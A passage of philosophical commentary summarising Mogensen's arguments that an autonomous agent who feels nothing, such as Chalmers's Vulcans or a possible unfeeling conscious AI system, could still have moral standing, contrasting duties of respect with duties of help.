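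Mogensen then argues that Artemis would have moral standing, meaning that people could wrong her. This is not obvious, because he also thinks that nothing could be good or bad for her. On many theories of welfare, a person's life goes well partly because of pleasure, happiness or other feelings. More generally, he finds it plausible that nothing is good for someone who feels nothing at all about it. Some philosophers think that goods such as knowledge benefit people whether or not they feel anything about them. He doubts that all such goods would be available to Artemis, but admits that he cannot raise a credible doubt about every one.

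Mogensen gives two arguments that people could wrong her anyway. The first is that people already owe each other more than concern for their welfare. It would be wrong to slip small amounts of meat into a vegan housemate's stew to improve her health, and just as wrong if she avoided meat for moral reasons that had nothing to do with her own good. For the second, he borrows David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious beings who have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. It seems monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat. Mogensen thinks the best explanation is that autonomy can give someone moral standing even if nothing can benefit or harm her.

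Because Vulcans are conscious, their example gives less support to the claim that an autonomous agent with no conscious experience at all would have moral standing. Mogensen is more tentative about this claim, and thinks autonomy may require consciousness, perhaps because an agent needs conscious experience to be justified in believing what it perceives. He supports this with cases like that of Block's patient, who detects things he cannot consciously see.

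Mogensen discusses artificial agents mainly to answer the worry that nobody like Artemis will ever exist. He cites a 2023 expert report, which concluded that people could realistically build conscious AI systems in the near term if consciousness depends on how a system is organised. Such systems might have goals and plans but no bodies, and on several theories emotions depend on the body. They might therefore be rational agents that feel neither happiness nor suffering. Mogensen thinks it would matter whether anything could be good for them, because claims to our help depend on welfare in a way that claims to our respect do not. A man who needs money for food has a claim on us that he would not have if he wanted the money for his church, even if he cares more about the church. So we might have a duty not to interfere with an unfeeling system's projects, but not the same duty to help with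 them.

Unlike Artemis, the joyless counter may feel a great deal about other things. But if Mogensen is right, other people can have a reason to leave him alone even if he feels nothing about grass. Suppose he has thought about how to spend a free hour, found that nothing else appeals to him, and decided to count. If his neighbour took his notebook away, she would be overriding a decision that was his to make, even though he would not be upset.
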